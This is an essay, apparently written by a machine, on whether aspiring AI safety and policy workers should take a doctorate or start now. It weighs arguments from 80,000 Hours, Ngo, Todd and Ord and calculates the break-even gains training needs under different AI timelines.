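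Political work can build on itself faster. According to 80,000 Hours, Sneha Revanur founded Encode, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI policy, at 15 and has run it for about six years. Encode backed SB 1047, a California bill on frontier AI that the governor vetoed in 2024. According to *Sneha Revanur on how a small team of activists helped pass…*, the failed campaign gave Encode a working relationship with the bill's sponsor and a broad coalition, and made legislators familiar with the idea of regulating frontier AI. It also led the governor to convene an expert commission, whose recommendations became the core of SB 53, which passed in 2025. A newcomer in 2025 could have joined the campaign for SB 53 but would not have had the relationships Encode built while working on SB 1047.

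### Learning on the job

The argument most relevant to someone who wants to build skills first is that AI safety jobs often teach the necessary skills better than preparation does. For example, the researcher who wrote about fellowship applications had done only technical research until 2024, in AI safety, machine learning and a little experimental physics, and planned to continue. They then almost turned down an offer to co-direct the Cambridge AI Safety Hub, which meant moving across an ocean. When they accepted, they planned to return to research after a year, perhaps through a doctorate.

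A year later they were managing hiring, staff, programmes and events at an AI safety organisation with a budget of several million dollars. They judged the move at least ten times as good as what they would otherwise have done. In the job they learned to manage people and projects, skills they consider much rarer in the field than research ability, and met many of the field's leading people. They also learned that they liked running organisations more than doing research, which they could not have found out from a doctorate.

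However, the researcher already had useful skills. They say that knowing how research works is especially valuable in such jobs because few applicants do. Their years of technical work had built career capital, though they had not planned to use it that way. They also mention a reason to stay in research. If AI will soon automate it, human researchers have only a short time to contribute, and organisational work can wait.

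Brief, well-chosen study can replace years of preparation for technical jobs. 80,000 Hours' *How to get good at something useful* gives the example of Daniel Ziegler, a recent graduate who could already program. He asked Dario Amodei, then a leading researcher at OpenAI, how best to enter technical AI safety. Ziegler then spent six weeks studying deep reinforcement learning with a housemate. They read 20 to 30 key papers and implemented the main algorithms, and he got a job as a research engineer on OpenAI's safety team. 80,000 Hours thinks this saved him at least several years.

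People still give the same advice. Madeleine L (2026) collected suggestions, mainly at a conference in Oxford in September, and sums them up in *Notes from seeking advice for entering (technical) AI safety (research)* as "Do things. Ideally with other people." Newcomers need to improve their views quickly, which they can do only if they have views for other people to correct.

All of this depends on getting a job that teaches well. Kate, in the 80,000 Hours guide, also went straight into the kind of work she cared about, and it held her back. Published success stories don't show how many people studied hard for six weeks and got no offer. The student can check some of this in advance by asking who would supervise the fellowship and what its former fellows are doing now.

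### A few decisive moments in policy

One writer on AI policy argued in the summer of 2026 that most career advice assumes a person's impact builds up steadily. In a normal career of more than 30 years, someone might achieve about the same amount each year, or slightly more with seniority, so a few unproductive years of study at the start reduce the total only slightly. The writer expects the years before superintelligence to be different. A few moments that nobody can reliably predict may account for most of what a person ever achieves in policy. On this view, a six-year doctorate is a bad plan because the most important moments might pass before the person finishes.

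The writer draws on the example of March 2020, when years of work on pandemics suddenly became relevant. Some of the people who mattered most then had no special preparation but were well placed and reacted quickly. The writer therefore recommends doing useful policy work now, building contacts and staying flexible enough to drop that work when an opportunity opens, and reviewing plans every few months. Many questions in AI policy are so new that nobody has more than a couple of years' head start. The writer has seen several people go from knowing very little to being leading experts on a narrow topic within 12 months.

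Interest among politicians is growing. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* reports that 40 current members of the US Congress have publicly discussed AGI or loss of control, up from a handful in early 2023. Only about three of them push for safety even when doing so hurts them. If an incident made the other members look for advice, they would probably first call people who already knew their staff.

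Expertise may also go out of date faster than a person can build it. According to Huxiu, Sohl-Dickstein told young researchers that a general-purpose model might soon need only a single prompt to produce a result that takes them two years. He said that if AGI could arrive within three years, they should not assume that the usual route from doctorate to tenure is safe. He advised them to choose problems on which better AI would help them, and named AI safety and governance among the fields worth entering, though he did not tell them all to leave academia.

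The policy argument assumes that being in the right place matters more than being well prepared. March 2020 supports that only in part, because some of the people who mattered that month had spent years writing pandemic plans that nobody had needed before. Jurkovic's first post also supports it only in part. He expected outsiders without much money, reputation or expertise to have little influence over what happens as AGI arrives, but he also told readers to work out what they still lacked for the jobs that would have influence.

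## The case for building skills first

The student could also put off safety work for now. Richard Ngo, who was working in AI safety at the time, argued in *The career and the community* (Ngo, 2019) that most effective altruists should spend the first few years of their careers, and possibly longer, building career capital. He thought the movement overrated its own organisations as places for new graduates to work and underrated employers elsewhere who might teach them more.

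Ngo argued that beginners achieve little at first. A new graduate costs an organisation money and takes up a supervisor's time, and he guessed that the graduate's work typically takes six months to two years to outweigh this. He also guessed that after some years elsewhere, the same person might be more than ten times as valuable in the same kind of job. He called the first guess "very uninformed" and was very uncertain about the second. But if they are even roughly right, someone who misses two years of junior work gives up very little.

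He also thought people could learn faster outside the movement, where almost all the best mentors for most skills work. A future researcher might look for a professor who supervises well, and a future operations manager might join a start-up run by someone who has already built several companies. They could take more risks, since succeeding in that job would not be their main goal. They would return with a track record, which makes hiring easier, need less supervision, and be less likely to embarrass an organisation in public.

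Some people who build skills elsewhere might do more good by staying there. Ngo wanted people who cared about these problems to become senior executives at places like the World Bank, where they could influence governments. It wouldn't be sensible to advise a student to stake a career on reaching such a position, but someone who has spent two years inside such an institution can judge much better whether it is possible.

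### Pressure to start early

Ngo thought graduates would lean towards effective altruist organisations even without being advised to. The movement's funders and advisers mostly work at these organisations, and younger members admire them and want to stay in their circle. Each organisation also wants the best applicants, so it encourages as many people as possible to apply. Others see how many people apply and conclude that the jobs must be worth having. Few people consider how much worse the sixth-best applicant for a post would be than the fifth.

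He therefore wanted the community's default advice to push the other way. He offered no data for this and warned that the post contained many unsubstantiated claims. Still, the mechanism he described would apply to AI safety fellowships with thousands of applicants at least as well as to the jobs he had in mind.

A member of 80,000 Hours' staff replied with the organisation's case against consulting, and suggested asking which option would put a person further ahead in their target field in five to ten years. The staff member's example of a better choice was a top think tank. Ngo agreed that this was a great first step, but said such jobs are few and new graduates rarely get them. So the two disagreed mainly about what people should do when they can't get a job that is both relevant and good training.

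Ngo's post did not discuss AI timelines, and he was thinking about what the movement would lack in 10 to 20 years. His later post, *AGI safety career advice*, had a different emphasis and described a young field with a lot to do and very few people to do it. He thought the most important qualifications for solving a problem were usually noticing it and being willing to try. A friend of his had held four jobs at four top alignment organisations, and none of the jobs had existed before she got in touch.

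### Being skilled in time for the decisive period

A commenter in an online debate about safety careers made a version of the argument that does account for timelines. The commenter thought AI that seriously threatened humanity's survival was at least six years away, and that safety work would be much more valuable shortly before it arrived. The commenter concluded that most people would have more than half of their impact more than five years later, so newcomers should focus on building skills quickly. Since most newcomers could not get a safety job or a fellowship like MATS, the commenter suggested ordinary AI jobs, preferably building applications rather than AGI.

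Another participant argued that late work might count for more. Researchers would have more capable AI systems to test their methods on, and developers would have to adapt those methods to real systems, which they probably can't fully do years in advance. AI would eventually take over much of the safety work, but by then the work would probably have become much more valuable, and companies might still need many people to supervise AI systems they didn't trust.

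One critic expected the opposite, arguing that once AI can do the work of an AI researcher, developers will be racing to get useful work out of systems they may not be able to trust. They will have to use whatever safety methods already exist, so someone has to invent those methods beforehand. The critic also expected companies to become more reluctant to hire as they got closer to that point, because they could not spare the time to recruit and train new staff.

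The two sides may be right about different jobs. Someone who wants to invent a new way of inspecting AI models has reason to start early, while someone who will install and run such tools could be most useful shortly before transformative AI arrives. But the point about hiring is a problem for anyone who plans to enter late. A person who spends five years in commercial AI and applies in the final year may be fully qualified and still not be hired, so they also need a job and colleagues in the field before the critical moments.

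The argument about timing also does not show that people should learn outside the field. If the decisive period began in 2033, someone who took a safety job in 2027 would reach it with six years of experience. The case for waiting depends on Ngo's claim that people learn faster elsewhere, and on how much of what they learn there carries over. Ngo thought most important skills, such as leading a team, transfer fairly well. The critic had found that, apart from building general skills such as programming and debugging, undergraduate research on image models helped little with later work on language models.

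People can also change their minds about what matters while building skills elsewhere. Another participant knew someone who disliked advertising, joined Google and gradually came to view advertising more favourably without hearing any new argument, then changed back after leaving. Ngo himself considered this kind of drift a serious concern.

The commenter who recommended skilling up meant the advice to apply only "until your timelines shorten". If Toby Ord's median date of 2038 is right, the student could finish the doctorate in 2032 and have six years to use it. If the AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027 is right, the student would have hardly any time to train.

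### How much people improve

Ngo gave little evidence that experience makes people so much better at their work. The 2026 edition of the 80,000 Hours guide gives much more. It reports that the average American worker's earnings rise by about 127% between the ages of 25 and 55, which suggests that most people take around 20 years to reach their peak.

The guide cites *What Do Data on Millions of U.S. Workers Reveal About Lifecycle Earnings* (Guvenen, Karahan and colleagues, 2021), which uses social security records for a tenth of American men. Average growth is 150% in the published article, so the guide's lower figure may come from an earlier version. To measure growth over a whole career, the economists followed men born between 1951 and 1957 who had earned more than a small minimum in at least 15 years, and ranked them by lifetime earnings. In the middle of the ranking, earnings rose by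 only about 60% from age 25 to 55. Earnings rose by the average amount only at about the 80th percentile. At the 95th percentile they reached 4.8 times their starting level, and in the bottom fifth they fell.

A student with an offer from a good doctoral programme may well end up in the upper part of that ranking, where experience seems to raise earnings most. But the ranking uses earnings over the whole career, so men whose pay rose quickly are near the top partly for that reason, and nobody knows at 25 where they will rank.

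Pay is also an imperfect measure of ability. Bryan Caplan, an economist whom 80,000 Hours cites, estimates that the last year of an American college degree raises earnings by roughly 30%, and each of the first three by only about 6%. Students presumably do not learn five times as much in their final year, so employers seem to be paying partly for the certificate, which helps people who need it to get a job but does not improve their research.

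For creative and scientific work, 80,000 Hours relies largely on a 1988 review by the psychologist Dean Simonton. Simonton reports that experts tend to peak between 30 and 60, when they produce several times as many important works a year as they did at 25. The peak comes around 30 in pure mathematics and theoretical physics, around 40 in psychology and chemistry, and around 50 in history, philosophy and medicine.

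Successful company founders tend to be middle-aged too. *Age and High-Growth Entrepreneurship* (Azoulay, Jones and colleagues, 2020) used American administrative data to identify the fastest-growing one in 1,000 new companies. Their founders were 45 on average when they started them, and the results were similar for technology companies. This is good evidence against the idea that founders do best when young, but it only partly supports Ngo, because the study also found that people with earlier experience in the same industry succeeded much more often. A future founder of an AI safety organisation might learn more from working at one than from ten years in an unrelated business.

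The figures for the US Congress are weaker evidence than they look. In the Congress elected in 2022, about 3.7 of every million Americans in their sixties held a seat, against 0.8 of every million in their thirties. 80,000 Hours concludes that a person's odds are more than four times higher in their sixties. But these figures include members who first won their seats decades earlier and kept them, so they don't measure a newcomer's chance of winning at either age.

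All of this evidence is observational. People who do well at 50 may have had advantages at 25 that training would not give someone else, and older people often hold senior posts because institutions promote by seniority. Experience seems very likely to make most people better at their work, but we cannot tell from these studies by how much.

### What two or three years add

The gains in these studies build up over decades, but someone who expects transformative AI soon has to decide about the next two or three years. According to US Bureau of Labor Statistics figures cited in a note in the 80,000 Hours guide, earnings grew by about 6.5% a year between 18 and 24, 3.3% a year between 25 and 34, and 1.9% a year between 35 and 44. At 3.3% a year, a 26-year-old's earnings would rise by about 7% in two years, 10% in three and 18% in five. Earnings do grow fastest in the early years, as people who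 favour building skills first would expect, but they would not normally come close to doubling in two years.

These workers also improved on the job. A person who enters AI safety work immediately should improve too, so only the extra improvement from training elsewhere counts in favour of waiting. If a newcomer's ability would grow by 10% in three years in a safety job and by 25% at an outside employer, the outside job would leave them roughly 14% more able than the safety job would.

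Averages may miss the cases that matter most. 80,000 Hours gives the example of someone in a career with little impact who could take a master's degree and qualify for research jobs that contribute far more. It thinks the right job, crash course or connections can sometimes make a person's impact many times larger. Average pay growth would hardly reflect such jumps, because most workers never make one. The case for training first is much stronger when a person needs the training to get a particular job. A civil servant who needs a security clearance for an AI policy post has a better reason to wait than one who only wants to feel more prepared.

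### Young fields

Most of the evidence comes from established fields, and people seem to reach the frontier of research sooner in new ones. *Age Dynamics in Scientific Creativity* (Jones and Weinberg, 2011) examined the ages at which 525 Nobel laureates in physics, chemistry and medicine did their prize-winning work. Age varied far more over time within each field than between fields, so a single peak age for each field can mislead. The average age for prize-winning work in physics since 1980 was 48.

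Physicists did prize-winning work unusually young while they were developing quantum mechanics. The share of this work by people aged 30 or under peaked at 31% in 1923. The share by people aged 40 or under peaked at 78% in 1934 and had fallen to 19% by 2000. Werner Heisenberg nearly failed his doctoral exams at 21 because he knew little about classical electromagnetism. Two years later he developed matrix mechanics, one of the first complete versions of quantum theory. Jones and Weinberg suggest that new discoveries had made some of the older training less important, and physicists of the time did cite unusually recent papers. But the shift towards theory, which people tend to do younger, may also have contributed, and the study could not establish what caused the change.

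If AI safety is at a similar stage, the student may not need five years of preparation to do original work. 80,000 Hours also notes that people can reach the front of a new field faster because nobody has much expertise in it yet. But even in 1923, more than two-thirds of the prize-winning work in physics came from people over 30, and Heisenberg had a doctorate. Nobel laureates are also a poor guide to how soon an ordinary researcher becomes useful. And parts of AI safety are not new. Getting a law passed, for example, requires knowing how legislatures work, and legislatures have changed much more slowly than AI.

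### Half of a ten-year horizon

In spring 2023, an Effective Altruism Forum user argued for patience, calling the idea "career longtermism". The writer had dropped out of one doctorate, worked in hospitality for just under a year and nearly finished a second doctorate before getting a policy job at 30. They felt they had learned far more from the hospitality job than from the first doctorate. The writer argued that people now retire later and change careers more easily, so a slow start need not prevent a useful career.

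A first-year doctoral student in economics, who had chosen the degree for its broadly useful skills, worried that academic research takes too long to have any effect. The writer replied that a catastrophe during the doctorate was probably unlikely, and that building broad career capital still made sense when nobody could predict which jobs AI would leave for people. The student answered that if AGI was ten years away, a doctorate would use up half the remaining time, so the concern held even without a catastrophe before graduation.

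Another commenter, aged 32, wanted to believe in career longtermism but thought timelines were probably too short for it. They had left university with almost no work experience, and after a first temporary job they took another seven years to find one they were truly happy with. People like this often don't choose a slow start, and advice to hurry does little to help them.

The economics student had a good reason to worry. A five-year doctorate that began in autumn 2022 would end in about 2027. If AGI arrived in 2033, as the student's ten-year example implied, the student would have about six years to use the training.

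## The case for fitting the plan to career stage

Benjamin Todd would give that economics student and a senior civil servant different advice. In May 2026 he said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that established people can focus on the short scenario because they have less room to improve, while younger people should usually aim at the medium one. On this view, whether to start now or build skills first depends on how much more useful a person could become, as well as on when transformative AI arrives.

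### Which scenario to aim at

Todd's three scenarios differ in what holds AI back. In the short one, very little holds it back, and automated researchers soon speed up their own improvement. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Your Biggest Lever*, another podcast interview from the same month, he guessed that five years of progress might then take a year or less. Powerful AI would exist before it had taken over most jobs and before there were comparably capable robots.

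In the medium scenario, chip factories reach full capacity in the late 2020s, and progress slows because companies have to build new ones. Automated research might not speed itself up much either. Todd still expects very rapid progress over three to ten years, driven by building far more chips, with really powerful systems by the end of the 2030s. In the long scenario, progress plateaus when revenue can no longer pay for larger models, and it resumes only with a new method or a richer economy. Todd thinks this scenario is looking less and less likely.

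Some people argue that everyone should act as if the short scenario holds. It is the most dangerous of the three because AI would arrive when the world was least prepared, so work aimed at it could do the most good. If AI arrives later, people can probably still change course.

Todd's counter-argument starts from someone who has just entered university. If AGI comes in 2029, that person may not have graduated, and they can do little about the short scenario whatever they choose. Todd guessed that someone who has spent ten years working their way up in government might be able to help 10 or even 100 times as much as a new graduate. If so, the student may do better to gamble on the medium scenario, even though AGI could arrive first and make the preparation useless.

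Todd then averages the two positions. A person's ability to help rises over the years while the leverage of work on AI falls, and he would aim for the year when the two curves cross. For most people, he thinks this comes a little after the short scenario. He sees a case for much more urgency than there was ten years ago, but he does not want anyone to plan as though only the next three years mattered.

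In The Cognitive Revolution interview, Todd said that people should plan for the time when they could have the most impact, which need not be the year AGI arrives. For someone focused on AI, that time is probably just before and just after AGI, and if the transition is slow, there may be important work for another 10 or 15 years. He therefore thinks everyone should plan over at least five to ten years. On this view, someone who enters the field late may still be able to contribute, at least in jobs that AI has not taken over by then.

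### A guess about seniority

Todd offered the 10 to 100 figure with a "maybe" and no data, and nobody has measured it. It is far larger than the usual growth in pay, but pay is a poor guide to influence. A senior official can sometimes change a regulation with one memo, which no new graduate can do, so a factor of ten seems quite possible for people who reach such posts.

Many people who aim for senior positions do not reach them. When Toby Ord described a sensible government career in July 2026, he supposed a 50% chance of a senior position on AI policy by 2035. If half of those who try become ten times as useful and the other half become twice as useful, they become six times as useful on average.

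Ten years may also be longer than the medium scenario allows. A student who joined a ministry in autumn 2027 would not have ten years' experience until 2037. If usefulness grows by the same percentage each year, someone who would be ten times as useful after ten years would be only about three times as useful after five, and someone who would be 100 times as useful after ten years would be ten times as useful after five. Real careers will not follow this pattern closely, because promotions come in jumps. But even a threefold gain would justify a good deal of patience.

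But people who are willing to wait to have an impact don't have to spend that time on more education. The official in Todd's example spent the decade working in government, and people reach that kind of seniority mostly by holding jobs. Todd's own history suggests the same. In about 2016 he published a short call for people to start working on AI, and he almost wishes he had followed the advice himself. He says those who did are now often very senior in the main nonprofits, safety research teams and governments, and they became influential by entering the field early. He was presumably thinking of the people who stayed and did well, so this doesn't tell us how a typical entrant fared.

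Others have risen by a less direct route. Jess Whittlestone studied philosophy at Oxford and wanted to continue in it, but could not see how to have a large impact that way. She explored several paths and worked at the Behavioural Insights Team on evidence-based policy, though not on AI. She then moved into AI ethics and policy, and eventually ran AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank.

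For the student with two offers, the argument from seniority supports the doctorate only if the doctorate leads to posts that a fellowship and five years of work would not. It may do so at a university or in some government science jobs. The advantage is less clear at a small nonprofit, where someone who joined in 2027 could be running a team by 2032.

### Preparing close to the work

A person who does need training can tailor it to the job they want. Daniel Ziegler's six weeks of study before he joined OpenAI's safety team were efficient partly because he had first asked a leading researcher there what to learn. Todd similarly recommends that job seekers ask people at an organisation they would like to join what they should do next to be in the best possible position for the job in three months.

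The student could spend a few weeks asking several safety teams that question before answering the university. If most of them would consider a strong candidate straight after the fellowship, five more years of training would be hard to justify. If they all wanted a long record of published research, the doctorate would look much better.

Short preparation also leaves a person free to take a longer course in 2030 if AI has stalled by then. People who try Todd's quick route into the field but get no offers after applying widely can spend the next year or two learning a useful skill in a start-up, in government or in another cause. Todd admits that getting no offers is common because many of the jobs are very competitive. Someone who follows his advice may therefore still build skills first, but only after trying to get a job in the field.

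Ziegler's example has limits. Few people can ask someone like Dario Amodei for a reading list, and some kinds of career capital can't be built that quickly. No course of study gives a person a minister's trust, and Todd's official would be so much more useful than the graduate mainly because of trust and seniority.

### Covering different scenarios with different people

Ord considers the same problem for the whole field. He thinks AGI could easily be more than a decade away, and Wiblin's summary of their July interview lists 14 mistakes he sees people make about timelines. Most concern forecasting, such as believing that the current benchmark is the last one AI has to pass, or predicting when companies could build a system instead of when they will. At least two concern planning: treating "we don't know" as permission to carry on as usual, and choosing the plan that minimises regret over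 the one that maximises impact.

In 80,000 Hours' *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord illustrated the mistake about regret with the example of writing a book, which takes about five years from first idea to worthwhile effect. He would feel awful if transformative AI arrived while the publisher was typesetting it. But he put the chance of transformative AI within five years at about 20%, so the book keeps about 80% of its expected value. Even a 50% loss, the figure Wiblin suggested, would matter little if the book did ten times as much good as the quicker alternative. Ord thinks people turn down such projects because they might end up feeling like "a chump", but that feeling is no reason to think the decision was wrong.

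Regret can also mislead in the opposite direction. A student who keeps a doctoral place mainly to avoid the humiliation of having given it up for nothing is making the same mistake.

Ord's 20% is from July, before the AI Futures Project shortened its forecasts. Someone who now put the five-year chance at 60% would expect to get only 40% of the value of a five-year project, so it would have to be two and a half times as good as the alternative to be worth starting. Founding an important institution might be that much better, but an average doctorate probably would not. Ord's discount is also slightly too small for long training, because a graduate's contributions would be spread over the years after 2032, and the chance that AI has already arrived rises each year.

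Even so, Ord recommends long projects only to some people. Of the plans that would produce results in the 2030s and would be a person's best option if AI were not a concern, he guesses that about half should give way to something quicker. He thinks people who can achieve something now should keep at it, and those with an unusual chance to build an institution or rise to an influential post over a decade should not abandon it because AI might come first. He was annoyed by blanket advice that everybody should work only on things that could show results within a year. Under that advice, someone in another profession who needed a year to learn AI policy would never switch, though Ord thinks switching may well be right for them.

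*Broad timelines* (Ord, 2026) includes completing a PhD and making a major career change among the actions that can pay off well after several years. Ord's best example is the field of AI governance. When he first met Allan Dafoe about ten years ago, Dafoe was trying to found the field, and Ord had to ask what "AI governance" meant. Hundreds of people now work in it, and governments are keen to have their advice.

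Ord wants the safety community to make sure that somebody is preparing for each plausible arrival date of transformative AI, so that no individual has to prepare for them all. One person who splits their time between a doctorate and lobbying will probably do both badly, but ten people can divide the work. If six of them take jobs in 2027, three start careers in government and one does a doctorate, the group has somebody useful in most scenarios, although some of the ten will have prepared for a scenario that didn't happen. Each person can then choose the scenario in which they have the greatest advantage over the others, which for a student is usually one where transformative AI arrives later.

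But nobody assigns people to scenarios, and nobody seems to know how the field is currently divided among them. Ord suspected that people already working on AI safety were betting too heavily on an early arrival, but he was not sure because the whole portfolio is hard to see. A commenter on his essay thought almost the reverse, that many people were researching problems other than alignment on the assumption that there was plenty of time, and that hardly any of their reports covered how anyone would solve those problems if time was short. A student who wants to work on the most neglected part of the portfolio has little to go on, so Ord addresses this advice to funders, career advisers and movement builders as well as to individuals.

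### What critics say, and the replies

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, agreed with much of *Broad timelines* but still thought most people should focus on short timelines. He gave a 25% chance that AI would fully automate AI research and development within two and a half years, and 50% within five. He also thought work had more leverage if AI came early. His reason most relevant to hedging was that, in his experience, work aimed at short timelines usually remains useful if AI takes longer, while work aimed at long timelines is less useful if AI comes soon. If he is right, a field that divides its people evenly between the scenarios has some people working on long timelines who would be more useful working on short ones.

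Ord accepted nearly all of this when Wiblin put it to him, but replied that the reasons do not apply to everyone. He gave the government career as an example of a long plan worth keeping. Ord and Greenblatt may disagree less about students than it seems. Greenblatt explained in a footnote that by "most people" he meant at least most of the labour supply weighted by quality, in which beginners would count for rather little.

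Readers might also suspect that the advice is convenient for the people who give it. An adviser who said that only those able to help by 2029 mattered would lose most of the audience, and Todd was promoting a new edition of his careers book. Qureshi's (2026) summary for 80,000 Hours gives the core message as being that almost anyone can help in a surprisingly wide range of ways. It is easy to welcome advice that lets students keep studying and experienced people use the skills they have. But a motive does not make an argument wrong, and Todd told students plainly that they might prepare for years and be too late. Ord reached a similar conclusion in his own essay before either of Todd's interviews, though he repeated it on 80,000 Hours' podcast.

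The risk of arriving too late has grown since May, when Todd cited an estimate by Jack Clark of Anthropic that AI research and development had a 60% chance of being automated by the end of 2028. The AI Futures Project's November forecast is earlier. Todd's rule is to aim somewhat later than the short scenario, so the target should move closer when that scenario does. A student who aimed at 2033 in May and accepts the November forecast might now aim at 2030 or 2031, before the doctorate would end.

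Todd has a partial answer for people who choose a long preparation anyway. He thinks that, without changing jobs, anyone can donate, publicly correct common misconceptions about AI, or help build political support for a pause. A doctoral student who spent a few hours a week in 2028 campaigning for a pause would contribute something if transformative AI came soon, even if the thesis came too late to matter.

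## Calculating how much a delay must pay back

Benjamin Todd advises students to aim for a year somewhat after the short scenario, but he doesn't give a figure for how much they would have to improve to make the wait worthwhile. This break-even gain can be calculated with fairly simple arithmetic. It is the increase in yearly contribution that training must bring to make up for the years it takes. The student should do the doctorate if it would improve their work by more than this, and otherwise start work in 2027.

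The answer depends heavily on how one treats the arrival date of transformative AI. The easiest case is a date that everyone knows.

### A known deadline

Suppose a person's work will stop mattering after exactly T years. Training takes d of those years, during which they contribute nothing. Afterwards they contribute 1 + g times as much each year as they would have without it. Starting at once gives T years of ordinary work, and training first gives T − d years of better work. Training therefore wins if

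(T − d)(1 + g) > T

which is the same as saying that g must be larger than d/(T − d).

With a five-year horizon and one year of training, the break-even gain is 25%. An example in the 80,000 Hours career guide slightly exceeds this. Someone who spends a year becoming 30% more productive for the next four does the equivalent of 5.2 years' work instead of five. That 4% margin would disappear if the horizon turned out to be four years and four months.

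The guide then cites college as a sign of how large such gains can be, since graduates earn around 50% more than people who stopped at high school. But an American degree normally takes four years. Over a five-year horizon, four years of training would need a gain of 400% to break even, and a gain of 50% is worth the delay only if the horizon is longer than 12 years. Long training is hard to justify because each extra year increases the loss and leaves less time to recover it.

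Training that doubles a person's yearly contribution makes up for the delay when the horizon is more than twice the length of the training. If the doctorate delayed the student's work by five years and doubled their yearly contribution, it would be the better choice only if AI arrived after autumn 2037. If it tripled their contribution, the cutoff would be spring 2035.

tlevin (2026), in *Timelines to what?*, a post for the blog of the funder Coefficient Giving, did the same sum for a policy career. Someone could take a two-year master's in public policy from January 2027 and be 40% more effective afterwards. If transformative AI arrives at the end of 2033, they have seven working years without the degree and five with it. Since 5 × 1.4 = 7, the two plans tie. But tlevin offered this calculation as a tempting mistake, because the end of 2033 was only a median.

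### When nobody knows the date

A median is the date by which a forecaster thinks an event has a 50% chance of having happened. Lawsen (2023) showed in *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines* how badly people can go wrong by reading a median as a deadline. In March 2023, Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts, gave July 2027 as the median date for the arrival of AGI. Anyone who planned around that date would have thought a six-year doctorate worthless.

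The same forecasts gave a 41% chance that AGI would arrive after January 2029 and a 9% chance that it had already arrived under the question's terms. Lawsen divided the 41% by the 91% chance that AGI was still to come, and found that a six-year delay would leave a career with 45% of its value. The delay would be worth it if it made the person a little more than twice as useful. Lawsen did not trust the forecasts enough to use them literally, and thought that greater uncertainty should spread the dates out further.

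A constant hazard rate is the simplest way to put such uncertainty into a formula. Call it h. The chance that AI has not arrived after t years is then e^(−ht), and someone who starts now can expect 1/h years of useful work. Someone who trains for d years first can expect e^(−hd)/h years of it, each worth 1 + g times as much. If nobody ever retires, training wins when

1 + g > e^(hd)

The right-hand side is 1 divided by the chance that AI has not arrived by the end of the training. Toby Ord's five-year book project in *Broad timelines* keeps 80% of its value, so by the same rule it has to be at least 25% better than a quick alternative. The risk that AI arrives soon after graduation cancels out if the hazard rate is constant, because someone who had started earlier would face it too.

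The table gives the break-even gain for several hazard rates.

| Hazard rate per year | Median wait for AI | One year of training | Two years | Four years | Five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 14 years | 5% | 11% | 22% | 28% |
| 0.1 | 7 years | 11% | 22% | 49% | 65% |
| 0.2 | 3.5 years | 22% | 49% | 123% | 172% |
| 0.4 | 1.7 years | 49% | 123% | 395% | 639% |

Ord's median, 2038, falls between the top two rows. A student who agreed with him would need the doctorate to raise their contribution by roughly a third, while one who assumed a hazard rate of 0.2 would need it to nearly triple their contribution.

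A hazard rate of 0.2 gives an average wait of five years, the same as a fixed five-year deadline. Under the fixed deadline, two years of training require a gain of 67% and four years require 400%. With the uncertain date, the figures are 49% and 123%. The uncertain date lowers the required gain, especially for longer training, because AI might take 10 or 15 years to arrive, which would leave the person many years to use what they learned.

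The Metaculus forecasts imply a hazard rate that falls over time, not the constant rate the simple formula assumes. Lawsen also reported the forecasts' 11% probability that AGI would arrive after 2050. If the rate is steady until 2029 and steady at a different level from then until 2050, the second rate is less than half the first. Someone who started work in 2023 could then expect roughly nine useful years before 2050, and someone who started six years later could expect a little over five. The delay would leave more than 55% of the career's value instead of 45%, and the break-even gain would fall from about 120% to about 80%. People who think the danger is concentrated in the next few years may therefore have somewhat less reason to avoid training than the simple formula suggests, provided that early work is not worth more for other reasons.

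### The cost of one year's delay

In the formulas so far, a person's contribution jumps once and then stays level. Government careers are more like a series of promotions, so even a short delay can mean a large loss of impact. tlevin (2022), in *(Even) More Early-Career EAs Should Try AI Safety Technical Research*, assumed that AI was about 20 years away and that a policy career would include about four promotions in that time, each roughly tripling a person's impact. On these assumptions, a one-year delay reduces lifetime impact by 10–20%.

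The loss is that large because someone who starts a year late misses the final year of their career, when they would have been most senior. Suppose each of five career levels lasts four years, and a year's work at successive levels is worth 1, 3, 9, 27 and 81 units. The whole career is worth 484 units, and the last year supplies 81 of them, or 17%.

In a comment on tlevin's post, Todd objected that the model works only if AI is certain to arrive in year 20, whereas for most people at the time 20 years was a median. He instead assumed a 5% chance of arrival each year and let productivity grow by 30% a year, up to 100 times its starting level. Under these assumptions, a one-year delay reduced lifetime impact by 6.6%. He concluded that a year of training is worth it if it raises future productivity by about 7% or leads to a path that is 7% better, which he thought might be pretty achievable.

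With no retirement date, a 5% yearly chance of arrival would make the loss from the delay exactly 5%, however quickly the person was promoted, because each year of the career would be 5% less likely to happen before transformative AI arrives. The other 1.6 points presumably come from retirement. When Todd changed the chance to 2% a year for the first decade and 7% after that, the loss rose to about 8%. The loss depends most on the yearly chance of arrival during the years when a person would do their most valuable work, and for a future senior official those may be well over a decade away.

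### Averages of several scenarios

Many people find it easier to think about a few scenarios than about a hazard rate. They can use a shortcut from a note in the 80,000 Hours guide, which is to estimate the horizon in each scenario and average the results into a single "effective" horizon. This horizon should depend mainly on the years they think most crucial. The shortcut works well for short courses, but it makes long ones look worse than they are.

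Suppose, as an invented case, that transformative AI is equally likely to arrive in three years or in 20, and that training takes four years. Someone who starts work now can expect an average of 11.5 years of work before it arrives. Someone who trains first would have no working years if it arrives in three years and 16 if it arrives in 20, for an average of eight. To break even, training must make each year of work 44% more valuable (11.5/8 − 1).

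Using the average horizon of 11.5 years in the first formula gives 4/7.5, or 53%. This is wrong because it subtracts four years of work in both scenarios, when the short one has only three years to lose. With two years of training, using the average would give exactly the right answer, because the person would finish before AI arrived in either scenario.

It is safer to work out what each plan achieves in each scenario and average the results than to use a single horizon. A single horizon of about 13 years could describe this case, but a different length of training would need a different number.

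The calculation also assumes that a year of work is equally valuable whenever AI arrives. If each year in the short scenario counted five times as much, perhaps because fewer people would be working on the problem, starting now would be worth 17.5 units, while training would still be worth 8(1 + g). The break-even gain would rise from 44% to 119%.

The master's example in *Timelines to what?* is even more sensitive to such weights. tlevin asked when people will make the decisions that matter most, rather than when AI will arrive. Ryan Greenblatt had endorsed rough figures that put 15% of the importance before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% later. tlevin assumed that the degree would make no difference after 2036, when the rest of a person's CV would matter more. Through 2036, someone who starts work at once gets 60 points. Someone who takes the degree misses the first 15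 and gets 1.4 times the other 45, which makes 63. The degree wins more clearly than in a version based only on when AI might arrive.

Then tlevin counted work as three times as valuable if transformative AI arrives before 2029. This gives the person who starts immediately 90 points, while the one with the degree still gets 63. To break even, the degree would have to make the person 100% more effective instead of 40%.

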